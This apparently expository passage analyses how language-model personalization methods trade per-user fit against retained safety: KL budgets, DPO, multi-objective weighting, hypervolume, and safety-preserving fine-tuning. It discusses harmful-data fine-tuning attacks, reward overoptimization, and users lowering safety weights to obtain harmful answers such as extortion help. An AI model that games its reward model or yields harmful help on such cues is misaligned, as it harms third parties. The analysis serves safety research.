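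DPO can also raise the probability of responses that never appear in its training data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs an example with three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never writes. Suppose the data show only that people prefer the first response to the second. DPO's loss then depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the model can minimise it by giving the second response a probability of zero. The loss does not determine how the remaining probability is divided between the first and third. The solution in the example puts 0.1 on the first response and 0.9 on the third. PPO puts all the probability on the first, because its KL penalty would be infinite if the model gave the third any probability.

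A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the KL here would be large but finite. The example still matters for personalization, since one user's choices cover only a small part of what a model can write. If the third response were a harmful answer, that user's data would do nothing to keep its probability low. A developer who uses DPO should therefore measure the trained model's KL on newly generated responses rather than assume that β has limited it.

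### KL as a measure of retained safety

A small KL limits how much the probability of a harmful answer can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses, such as all harmful answers to a request, differ by at most √(KL/2). If the KL on that request is 0.02 nats, the probability of a harmful answer can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing, and the smallest target in the PPO sweep was 3 nats.

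A sharper limit exists when the original probability is known. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time. The smallest KL that raises this to a probability q is q·ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.99), which leads to these worst cases:

| KL on the request (nats) | Largest change by Pinsker's inequality | Highest possible rate of harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
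| 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 36 |
| 3 | no limit | 77 |

These figures describe what a KL budget permits. Training towards a harmless preference may never come near them, but the user's safety then comes from the preference rather than the budget.

KL budgets small enough to give a useful guarantee are rare in practice. Some researchers report KL per token, which makes it look smaller. A model with a KL of 0.1 nats per token has a total KL of about 10 nats over a 100-token answer. Keeping the total within 0.02 nats would allow only 0.0002 nats per token on average, which would leave little room for adapting to individual users.

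A KL budget is also usually an average over prompts. Suppose a user sends 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful, and the developer allows an average KL of 0.02 nats. The total allowance is 20 nats, and training could use all of it on the harmful prompt. Turning a 99% refusal rate into certain compliance takes only 4.6 nats. If the developer computes the average on ordinary prompts alone, the budget places no limit on harmful ones. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) chose an averaged limit to represent later fine-tuning because it lets the model change a lot on prompts related to the new task.

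Their experiments measure KL and safety together, but for ordinary fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning to individual users. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Mistral model to respond safely to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's school math problems, varying the learning rate and length of training, with and without LoRA. Safety scores fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew, so KL was informative for comparing different amounts of the same fine-tuning. Near 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness also collapsed.

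Models with the same KL could still differ widely in safety. Larger models lost less safety, and the method of safety training also mattered. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared GRPO, a relative of PPO, with their own method, FRPO, which prepares for later changes by maximising the lowest average reward that any model within a certain KL of the trained one would earn. Across 48 fine-tuning settings for the Mistral model, the FRPO versions kept more safety than the GRPO versions, even when fine-tuning had moved them only slightly.

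In another experiment, they trained five Mistral versions further on general helpfulness and adjusted β so that each moved about the same KL from its starting point. The versions formed a frontier between helpfulness and safety. Those with the strongest preparation kept more safety and gained less helpfulness, while the GRPO version was among the most helpful and the least safe. A chart with KL as the safety axis would show all five as about equally safe.

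Models with a larger KL can even retain more safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues varied the KL budget of safety training, measuring from the model as it was before that training. Among budgets that left the model's helpfulness and the variety of its outputs intact, models with a larger KL had higher safety scores after later fine-tuning. They suggest that a tight budget leaves FRPO too little room to find a model whose safety survives further changes. The result shows that distance from a starting model is different from loss of safety. For example, rewording a refusal in a style the user prefers can add many nats of KL without making anyone less safe. The result doesn't mean that a larger budget for personalization would be safe, because personalization starts from a model that already has its safety training.

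A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing refusals directly and treating KL as a setting to vary. A developer who also needs KL as an early warning will learn more by measuring it on a fixed set of harmful requests and reporting the highest values with the average.

### Equal KL under different methods

Reward-against-KL charts are hardest to interpret when the methods change the model in different ways. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the weights. The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives its KL as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 nats for eight answers and about 3.9 nats for 128. Diaconescu and colleagues used eight answers when they picked the one closest to a user's profile. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO typically uses much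 more KL than best-of-n sampling.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement in reward. It also uses more KL before it reaches overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The relation between proxy and gold reward was similar for the two methods. The proxy reward is therefore a better scale than KL for comparing them. A chart with KL on one axis will make best-of-n look better even where their answers are about equally good at a given proxy reward.

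The difference can be even larger for safety. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-128 can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the 128 samples is harmful, which has a probability of about 1.3%, however badly the reward model judges them. A method that changes the weights could raise the probability of a harmful answer to about 50% with the same KL of 3.9 nats on this request, so only best-of-128 usefully limits harm at this KL.

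Changing the weights by DPO also leads to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to measure how often the trained model's answers won against those in the dataset, and fitted the win rates with the formula

R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants. This fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The formula rises to a peak at ln d = a/b − 1 and then falls, so every model beyond the peak is dominated by one with less KL and a higher win rate. A correction for the length of answers changed the frontier between KL and win rate but did not cure the decline, and may have made it worse.

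In earlier work on reward models, the constants depended on the amount of preference data and the size of the reward model. A model fitted to one user's few choices would probably peak at a smaller KL than one trained on pooled data. If so, a single KL budget for all users would push some users' models past their peak, reducing fit and perhaps safety.

### How many points a curve needs

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) make a model safer by placing 50 trained vectors in front of every prompt, without changing the model's weights. They train the vectors first to imitate a safer model and then with DPO. They draw a frontier from three points by training with three values of β and measuring the toxicity and perplexity of the resulting text. Higher perplexity suggests less fluent writing. The axes are safety and fluency, and neither measures fit to individual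 users.

| β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly lower | above 14 |

Arif and colleagues call this "a clear Pareto frontier" and place its knee, the point after which further safety requires a large increase in perplexity, at β = 0.3. None of the three models in the table dominates another, so they do form a Pareto frontier, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off. If toxicity and perplexity were unrelated, three models would still rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures one time in six. The chance falls to 1 in 24 for four models and 1 in 120 for the five in Sabbaghi and colleagues' helpfulness experiment. Arif and colleagues also describe the safety gain from β = 0.3 to 0.7 as marginal. A little noise in the toxicity score could reverse it, and β = 0.7 would then be dominated.

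The position of the knee is less certain than the existence of the frontier. With three points, only the middle one can be a knee, so its apparent position depends largely on the choice of settings. The real bend could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

In these results, a larger β went with less toxicity and higher perplexity, as if the model had moved further from the reference model, which in this case is the toxic one. In the exact solution, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The discrepancy may arise because β also scales DPO's updates, so a larger β can move the model further in a short training run before it settles. β therefore did not work as a KL budget in the way the formula predicts. Plotting each model at its measured KL would have shown this.

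The spacing of the settings can matter as much as their number. In the example of blunt and polite answers, the four values of β from the DPO experiment give these exact solutions:

| β | Probability of the preferred answer | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | nearly 1 | 0.69 |

Two of the four runs land on almost the same point, and none falls between 0.73 and 1. A researcher could avoid this by running a few widely spaced settings first, then adding more wherever the measured points are far apart.

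The number of points needed also depends on the claim. Two models, each trained with several seeds, are enough to show that one system dominates another at a single point. A developer who must meet a safety floor needs only settings whose measured safety lies just above and just below it. Showing that one method is better everywhere requires points close enough together to reveal any crossing of the curves, and repeated runs to show that the gap between the curves is larger than the variation between seeds.

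## Models that take a user's weights as input

A developer can also describe a user by how much they care about each of several objectives. Someone who mostly wants helpful answers might have a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The weights always add up to 1. A separate reward model scores responses on each objective, and training for this user maximises

w₁·J₁ + w₂·J₂,

where J₁ and J₂ are the model's average scores on the two objectives. The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every set of weights. To avoid that cost, researchers have built single models that take the weights as an input, and have blended a few separately trained models.

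The charts in this literature usually plot helpfulness against harmlessness, and both scores come from reward models trained on many people's judgements, so neither axis measures fit to an individual user. That fit would be the sum of the scores under the user's weights, which already includes harmlessness. Most of the experiments also start from models without safety training, so they measure how much harmlessness is added by training rather than how much is retained. The methods for covering a range of users still apply to personalization, as do the problems in scoring the resulting curves.

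### Training one model on many weights

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, extend DPO to a model that receives the weights along with the prompt. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. Give the model these weights and compute one DPO loss for each objective.
3. Multiply each loss by its weight, add the results, and adjust the model to reduce the total.

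The language model receives the user's weights through eight trained vectors placed in front of the prompt. Small networks turn the weights into a matrix that rescales these vectors.

Ren and colleagues also prove that a developer can change β, the setting that keeps the model close to the reference model, after training. If s₀(y) is the reference model's score for a response and s(y) the trained model's, then

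(1 − 1/c)·s₀(y) + (1/c)·s(y)

is an optimal score for a β that is c times larger. With c = 2, this is simply the average of the two scores. If the reference model had safety training, a larger c might bring back some of its refusals, but Ren and colleagues demonstrated the formula on search ranking, where there is nothing to refuse.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, write the weights into the prompt as numbers and train with PPO. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, adds a second goal to the weighted reward, which is to match the model's average scores to the weights. In their motivating example, a simulated fisherman can fish or gather wood. When they trained PPO on the weighted sum alone, at nine weight settings from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective dominated the solutions. A single model trained with their method stayed on the frontier and close to the requested proportions.

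Matching the weights can have an unwanted effect when one objective is harmlessness. Suppose a user has weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, model P scores (0.8, 0.2) and model Q scores (0.8, 0.6). Q dominates P. But P matches the weights exactly, while Q has a mean squared mismatch of (0² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.08. Q's weighted reward is 0.76 and P's is 0.68, so Q leads by 0.08 on one goal and trails by 0.08 on the other. If any mismatch counts against a model, training favours P whenever the matching goal has more influence than the weighted reward. The user gave harmlessness a low priority, but never asked for less of it than the model could provide for free. (He and colleagues tolerate mismatches below a threshold and rebalance the two goals during training, so the effect need not occur in every run.)

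The frontier also depends on which weights the model is trained on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that drawing mostly balanced weights gave a good frontier between harmlessness and helpfulness, but made the frontier between humour and helpfulness collapse. Drawing more extreme weights restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, starts each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and keeps shifting the distribution of random weights towards those on which the current model performs worst. They report the best frontier on most of their tasks, with the largest gains in regions that a fixed distribution leaves under-trained. A developer who tests only a few common weights could therefore miss users for whom the model performs badly.

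### Utility functions in place of weights

A weighted sum treats every extra point of harmlessness as equally valuable, but some users may care a lot about harmlessness up to a certain level and very little above it. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents such preferences with ten utility functions, each a small neural network that turns a response's scores into one number. The networks are trained to differ from each other in values and slopes, and constrained so that a higher score on any objective always raises utility. A function can therefore place very little value on harmlessness, but it cannot prefer a more harmful response when the other scores are equal.

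Cheng and colleagues then teach the language model to associate each function with a kind of response. They score every response in the training data and compute its utility under all ten functions. Because the functions have different scales, they convert each utility to a percentile among all responses. They find the function that gives the response its highest percentile, add that function's number to the prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. In two further rounds, the model writes new responses, and the researchers label them the same way and train it on the better ones.

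A new user can state weights or rate a few example responses, and the system picks the function that fits best. Everyone assigned to the same function gets the same behaviour, so ten functions allow for only ten types of user. Five functions gave a narrower frontier than ten, and fifteen gave little further improvement. That test used two objectives at a time and pooled reward models, so it doesn't show how many types real users would need.

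Cheng and colleagues prove that the behaviour attached to each function is Pareto-optimal if the model maximises that function, which fine-tuning on labelled responses doesn't guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues also asked twelve volunteers to compare UC-MOA with Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an earlier method that writes target scores into the prompt. Each volunteer saw five pairs of responses and chose the response in each pair that better combined humour and helpfulness. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. The reported p < 0.001 comes from a test that treats the votes as independent, although all twelve people judged the same five pairs. The volunteers also judged by a shared standard instead of their own weights, so the vote measures general quality more than fit to individual users, and it does not measure safety.

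### Blending separately trained models

Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages their weights. In this subsection "parameters" will mean the numbers inside a model, to keep them apart from the user's weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the helpful and the harmless model, the user gets

θ = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂.

Personalized Soups applied the same idea to preferences such as expertise and style later that year, and gave its name to the P-SOUPS dataset.

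Averaging two models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. Suppose a model's output is the product of its two parameters. Models with parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0. A blend can therefore fall below the straight line between the two models' scores, which choosing between them at random would achieve on average. Starting all the models from the same parameters makes such conflicts less likely, and Lee and colleagues list this as a requirement of the method.

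Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters. The exact solution from the previous section shows why this could work. The best model for objective m gives response y a probability proportional to p(y)·exp(rₘ(y)/β). Raising each model's probability to the power of the user's weight and multiplying the results gives

p(y)·exp((w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y))/β),

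which is, up to a constant, the exact solution for the user's weighted reward. The result holds for whole responses. MOD applies the rule one token at a time, so it is only approximate, and it has to run every model at each token.

Both methods need a trained model for each objective, which is impractical when users differ in many ways. *MATO* (2026) uses a dataset with 107 user preferences and adjusts their weights while the model writes. The main test has 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences, and two language models grade the responses from 1 to 5 on each preference. The Pareto frontier plots helpfulness against humour, so the method's effect on safety remains unmeasured.

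### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers often compare whole frontiers by hypervolume. With two measures, hypervolume is the area that a frontier dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. Each operating point covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and overlapping areas count once.

In an invented example, front A has the points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7), and front B has only (0.7, 0.65), where the first number is per-user fit and the second is retained safety. No point dominates another. The rectangles from the reference point (0, 0) to A's two points have areas of 0.27 and 0.42 and overlap by 0.18, so A's score, the total area they cover, is 0.51. B's score is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

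| Reference point | Front A | Front B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.51 | 0.455 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If the developer requires at least 0.5 on both measures, A's point at (0.9, 0.3) no longer counts, and B scores higher. A minimum for safety alone doesn't reverse the ranking here, since A still leads when the reference point is (0, 0.5). The reference point should therefore be based on the levels the developer would accept on both measures. It should also be chosen before the results are known, because someone who has seen them could pick the point that favours a particular method.

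Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They compared COS-DPO with separate DPO runs on weighted sums of the losses, and with a blend of DPO models, using 11 sets of weights. They plotted the DPO loss for each objective, so lower was better, and calculated hypervolume from a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). Small differences in published hypervolumes can depend on the choice of reference point.

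| Method | GPT-2 | Alpaca-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| separate DPO runs | 0.1767 | 0.1687 |
| blended DPO models | 0.1840 | 0.1427 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.1689 |

COS-DPO has a clear lead on GPT-2, but on Alpaca-7B its front's area is only 0.0002 larger than that of the separate runs. Moving the reference point to (1.2, 1.2) would add a strip 0.1 wide along two sides of each front's area, and the strips would be longer for a front that reaches lower losses. This would erase COS-DPO's lead on Alpaca-7B if the separate runs' best loss on one objective were 0.002 lower than COS-DPO's and the best losses on the other were equal.

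Hypervolume also rises with the number of points. Suppose the true frontier is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the reference point is (0, 0). Five evenly spaced points on the line have a hypervolume of 0.375, and eleven have 0.45, which is 20% higher even though the frontier is the same.

### A comparison of six methods

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of trading helpfulness against harmlessness. The experiments used the base version of Llama-2 7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses. Two public reward models built on GPT-2-large scored the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. After training, each model answered 2,000 test prompts, and the average scores gave one point per set of weights.

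ParetoHqD trains a separate model for each set of weights but needs very little data. The method scores all responses in the dataset and keeps those that no other response dominates. If there are too few, it also keeps the responses that are undominated among the rest. It then draws a line from the ideal point, where both scores are at their maximum, in a direction set by the user's weights, and trains on the 100 responses nearest to the line. A second stage adds 50 responses chosen in a similar way from text written by the newly trained models.

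| Method | How it serves different weights | Weight settings | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MORLHF | a model per setting, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.38 | 35 |
| Rewarded Soups | averages two models' parameters | 11 | 0.36 | 31 |
| MOD | mixes two models' predictions | 11 | 0.35 | 50 |
| MODPO | a model per setting, trained by a version of DPO | 5 | 0.51 | 14 |
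| RiC | one model with target scores in the prompt | 11 | 0.63 | 42 |
| ParetoHqD | a model per setting, trained on selected responses | 11 | 0.75 | 7 |

ParetoHqD leads by a wide margin, but the comparison is uneven. MORLHF and MODPO were tested at only five settings because training them took a lot of compute. If six more settings raised MODPO's score by 20%, as in the straight-line example, it would reach about 0.61, close to RiC but still well below ParetoHqD. Gu and colleagues' hypervolume table doesn't give the reference point. ParetoHqD also selects its training data with the same two reward models that score the final answers, so part of its lead could come from learning to produce answers that those models score too highly.

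The last column gives reason to doubt the baselines. Gu and colleagues count a response as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words. They blame weighted sums, which they think mix training examples that reflect conflicting preferences. But in their own results, using a small set of high-scoring examples seems to matter much more than how a method uses the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on the large dataset already gave a collapse rate of 36%. With a small training set, the rate was 6.7% when they picked the examples by weighted sum and 6.1% when they picked them with ParetoHqD's line. The baselines might have done better with a better starting model.

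Collapsed answers also complicate the harmlessness score. One test prompt comes from someone who wants an executive's home address to extort him, and several baselines answered with little more than "What?". That answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model can detect a dangerous request. A test of retained safety should count refusals separately from broken text.

UC-MOA's experiments used the same base model, dataset and reward models, and also included MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and RiC. Cheng and colleagues plot frontiers for UC-MOA beyond those of all three, but don't report hypervolumes. ParetoHqD and UC-MOA each beat RiC in tests run by their own developers, but those results don't show which of the two is better.

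### Points that weighted sums miss

A sweep of weights can miss a balanced model, as it missed system B in the first example. Suppose three models have (fit, safety) scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on fit and 1 − w on safety, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced model never has the highest sum. The sweep would return only the two extremes, which have a hypervolume of zero measured from (0, 0). Adding the balanced model raises the hypervolume to about 0.20.

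Other rules do find the balanced model. It has the highest minimum score (0.45 against 0) and the highest product of scores (about 0.20 against 0), and it lies exactly on ParetoHqD's line for equal weights, which runs from (1, 1) towards (0.5, 0.5).

It's unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Gu and colleagues demonstrated it on a subset of HH-RLHF that they built to have an inward-curving front. Selecting by weighted sum took no training examples from the curved part. The full dataset's front bulged outward, and Ren and colleagues note that weighted sums can recover all of a front with that shape.

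For average scores, a sufficiently flexible model could also imitate choosing at random between two other models, so the true front can't curve inward. A weighted sum then has trouble finding intermediate trade-offs only where the front is straight, because every weight except one selects an end of the straight part. This may explain the one-sided solutions in the fisherman task.

If a coin flip chooses between models that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), every answer comes from a model that fails completely on one measure. A user who needs each answer to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe is better off with the balanced model. Utility functions can express this preference if the developer applies them to single responses, as Cheng and colleagues do, rather than to averages.

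### Who sets the weight on safety

Users of these systems can lower the weight on harmlessness. Gu and colleagues report that ParetoHqD gave useful answers that could contain harmful information when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused some malicious requests when it was all on harmlessness. This kind of responsiveness is a strength according to He and colleagues, who call it "controllability". A curve from such a system shows how much safety a user can trade away on purpose. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the personalization tax appeared even though nobody had asked for less safety.

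A provider could set a minimum weight on harmlessness, but that doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the harm. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on harmlessness and 0.4 on helpfulness, and answering a harmful request scores 1 point lower on harmlessness than refusing. The weighted sum still favours answering if the answer scores more than 1.5 points higher on helpfulness. If the weights are written into the prompt, as in MAESTRO, users could also type their own unless the model is trained to ignore them.

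Lin and Brown take safety out of the user's control by making the safety part of the reward the same for all users, a penalty K for every unsafe action. They show that every user prefers safe behaviour if K is greater than 2·L·R, where L is the number of steps in the task and R is the maximum size of the user's own reward at each step. This is because a safe course of action earns at least −L·R, while an unsafe one earns at most L·R − K. With ten steps and rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 20.

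Users who can lower the weight on safety can remove the protection it provides. Suppose a user's own reward for an answer lies between −1 and 1, an unsafe answer carries a safety penalty of 1, and the weights are w on safety and 1 − w on the user's reward. The safe answer is then certain to win only if w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/3. Below that, a user whose reward favors the unsafe answer strongly enough will get it.

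Lin and Brown also ran a small test with text, in which the system chose between two candidate responses. One simulated user supplied 80% of the preference data and another supplied 20%. The two users ranked three categories of response differently, but both preferred safe responses to harmful ones. Training on a new task's reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a safety cost of 0.24. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.25 on the learned preferences gave almost the same result (0.94 and 0.22). Their method, which builds new behaviour out of behaviours that the users approved of, reduced the safety cost to zero but also reduced the reward to 0.75. At least part of that loss was unavoidable, because the task's reward ignored safety and sometimes favoured the harmful response.

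The argument for letting users set the weight is strongest where "harmless" mostly means inoffensive. In one test, Gu and colleagues asked a model for pranks with a pen. It suggested crude sexual jokes with full weight on helpfulness, and hiding money around the house with equal weights. An adult who prefers the crude jokes has a reasonable claim to them. Applying the same penalty to everyone would impose other people's taste, and it assumes an agreement about safety that may not exist. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some preference labels in their robot simulations, safety got worse while task reward barely changed. Real disagreement about what is safe might have a similar effect.

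The argument for a shared constraint is strongest when someone other than the user bears the harm. A user planning extortion may well put no weight on harmlessness, but he has no right to give up his victim's safety. The provider should therefore set the constraint on harm to others, while users can reasonably control tone, crudeness and many risks that fall only on themselves. A single harmlessness score can't support this division because it gives crude jokes and help with extortion the same weight. The developer would need to label the two kinds of harm separately and plot only harm to others on the safety axis. Users' tolerance for crude language would then count toward per-user fit.

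## Penalty weights and safety constraints during fine-tuning

A developer can build safety into the training objective by adding a penalty for lost safety or setting a limit on it. The experiments in this section adapt models to tasks, such as solving school math problems, rather than to individual users, so their charts show task accuracy instead of per-user fit. A developer could train a user's LoRA adapter with the same penalty or limit and test it on the same harmful requests. The size of the trade-off may differ, however, because a math problem has one right answer, while a user's preferences are vaguer and the data on them scarcer. Some experiments also simulate an attack by mixing many harmful examples into the training data, and few users' histories would resemble that mix.

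### A fixed weight on the safety loss

The simplest objective adds two losses:

α·L_safety(θ) + (1 − α)·L_task(θ).

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the task data. L_safety measures how badly it predicts safe answers, such as refusals, to a separate set of requests. Minimising this sum is the weighted problem from the first section with λ = α/(1 − α). Chen and colleagues' values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, correspond to α between 0.09 and 0.47, so they always gave safety less weight than the task.

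Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, varied α while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task: math, database code, conversation summaries and toxic prompt detection. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of malicious instructions the model follows. For each task, they looked for the range of α that significantly improved task performance with a controlled loss of safety. The range was fairly wide for code and narrow for math, where safety fell sharply outside it. The ranges for some tasks barely overlapped.

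Zhang and colleagues give no numerical limits for "significant" and "controlled", so the limits of each range are a matter of judgement. Their formula puts α on the safety loss, but they write that raising α improves task performance and weakens safety. Either the formula or the description must have the weights reversed, though the useful range would differ by task in both cases.

The range differs because α sets how much the task loss must fall to offset a given rise in safety loss, and how much it can fall depends on the data. Suppose a change to the model raises the safety loss by 0.2, and lowers the task loss by 0.4 on a math dataset but only 0.1 on a code dataset. The change lowers the weighted objective for math when α is below 2/3 and for code when α is below 1/3. At α = 0.5, training would reduce safety for math but not for code. Users' datasets would differ in the same way, so one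 α wouldn't suit everyone.

The length of training also affects how much safety is retained. SafeTune, one of the weighted methods, mixes safety examples into the task data. When Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune the Llama model on code, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 20.0% after 5 passes through the data, 28.0% after 10 and 38.5% after 20. Researchers therefore can't use a sweep of α at 5 passes to predict the curve at 20 passes.

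Zhang and colleagues' own method, which has no penalty weight, compares the task gradient with the gradient for a single safety example at each training step. If the two conflict, it removes the main directions of the safety gradient from the task gradient. On a mixture of math and harmful data, this gave an attack success rate of 0% and a math accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 97.4% and 84.9% for plain fine-tuning. The closest competitor, DeepAlign, reached 1.5% and 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues' method dominated all four weighted methods in the comparison, but each of those was reported at a single operating point, and in the earlier sweep the best weight depended on the task.

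### Theoretical bounds on the two losses

Chen and colleagues prove limits on what a penalty weight can achieve. They define the safety gap as how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the original safe answers than the best possible model would, and the capability gap as the same quantity for the task. They assume that log-probabilities are bounded in absolute value by a constant B, and that the model is flexible enough to match the answers in any of the datasets.

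Let θ minimise L_task + λ·L_safety, and let θ′ be a model that fits the safety data perfectly. The total for θ can't exceed the total for θ′, so

λ·(L_safety(θ) − L_safety(θ′)) ≤ L_task(θ′) − L_task(θ) ≤ 2B.

The excess safety loss is therefore at most 2B/λ, so doubling the weight λ halves this bound. The full bound on the safety gap also includes terms for the mismatch between the safety data used in fine-tuning and the data from the model's original safety training. These terms don't depend on λ. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often lack the original data.

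Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch with Orca as the original dataset. They compared two substitutes that shared a set of prompts but had answers from different models. The safety gap was smaller at every positive λ when the answers came from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers, than when they came from an older model. Orca itself left the smallest gap. Two research groups could therefore get different curves from the same method and weights if they used different safety data.

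The bound on the capability gap is

λ·Σ D(x)·KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

where the sum runs over prompts x that occur in both datasets, and D(x) is the share of the safety data that x makes up. If shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data and the divergence on each is 2 nats, the bound at λ = 0.5 is 0.1 nats. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for every λ. The bound grows without limit as λ rises, but the actual loss may level off, because even a huge weight can only make the model give the safe answers on shared prompts. In the experiments, code data, which overlapped little with Orca's general text, gave the smallest capability gap.

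For personalization, this suggests that a safety penalty reduces fit only slightly when a user's requests have nothing in common with the harmful ones. It would reduce fit more for someone like the vaccine researcher in Tan and colleagues' example. However, the proof assumes that a model can learn its answer to each prompt separately. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients for math and code mostly pointed against the safety gradient, even though such data has little to do with harmful requests. Fit and safety can therefore conflict in a real model even when the bound predicts no conflict.

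Chen and colleagues also tried limiting how far the weights could move from the original model, a method that needs no safety data. This could keep the safety gap small, but it left a larger capability gap than the safety penalty did.

### Limits on the average cost

With a constraint threshold, the developer chooses a level of safety and leaves the exchange rate to the training algorithm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Their ideal constraint required a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they constrained the average instead:

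average cost + d ≤ 0.

A larger d is stricter here because the average cost must be at most −d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the same limit as average cost ≤ d, so a larger d is looser. Comparing sweeps from different papers therefore requires checking the sign in front of d.

Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below. Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, and human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful afterwards. They also report a better balance between the two than with a fixed weight. With personal models, λ could settle at a different value for each user, so the developer could apply one limit to everyone even if the scale of the reward varied between users.

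A limit on average cost can allow severe failures. If 95 responses have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, so the model meets a limit of d = 0 even though 5% of its responses are very harmful. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), many later methods also replaced the limit on each response with a limit on the average.

A model may also meet the limit in training but exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by training against a pessimistic estimate, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then test the model on held-out prompts and reject it if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is too high. This makes the average more reliable, but good responses can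 still offset bad ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of its average.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often safety gets worse. For each safety example i, let Δᵢ be the fall in the log-probability of the safe answer, measured from the reference model. Their constraint is

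share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ ε.

The main experiments set τ to 0.1 nats and ε to 0.05. A drop of 0.1 nats in a safe answer's log-probability makes the answer about 10% less likely, and at most 5% of the examples may have a larger drop. A limit on the average drop could miss large drops on a few examples. If the drop is 5 nats on 1% of the examples and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.05 nats, but the safe answers to those 1% have become about 150 times less likely.

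The share of examples above τ changes in jumps, so it gives training no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the average of a ramp,

max(1 + β·(Δᵢ − τ), 0),

which is at least 1 for every example above the threshold. If the average ramp is at most ε, the share above the threshold can't exceed ε either. Their value of β is 10, and with τ = 0.1 the ramp reduces to max(10·Δᵢ, 0). The constraint in the main experiments is therefore equivalent to

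average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005 nats.

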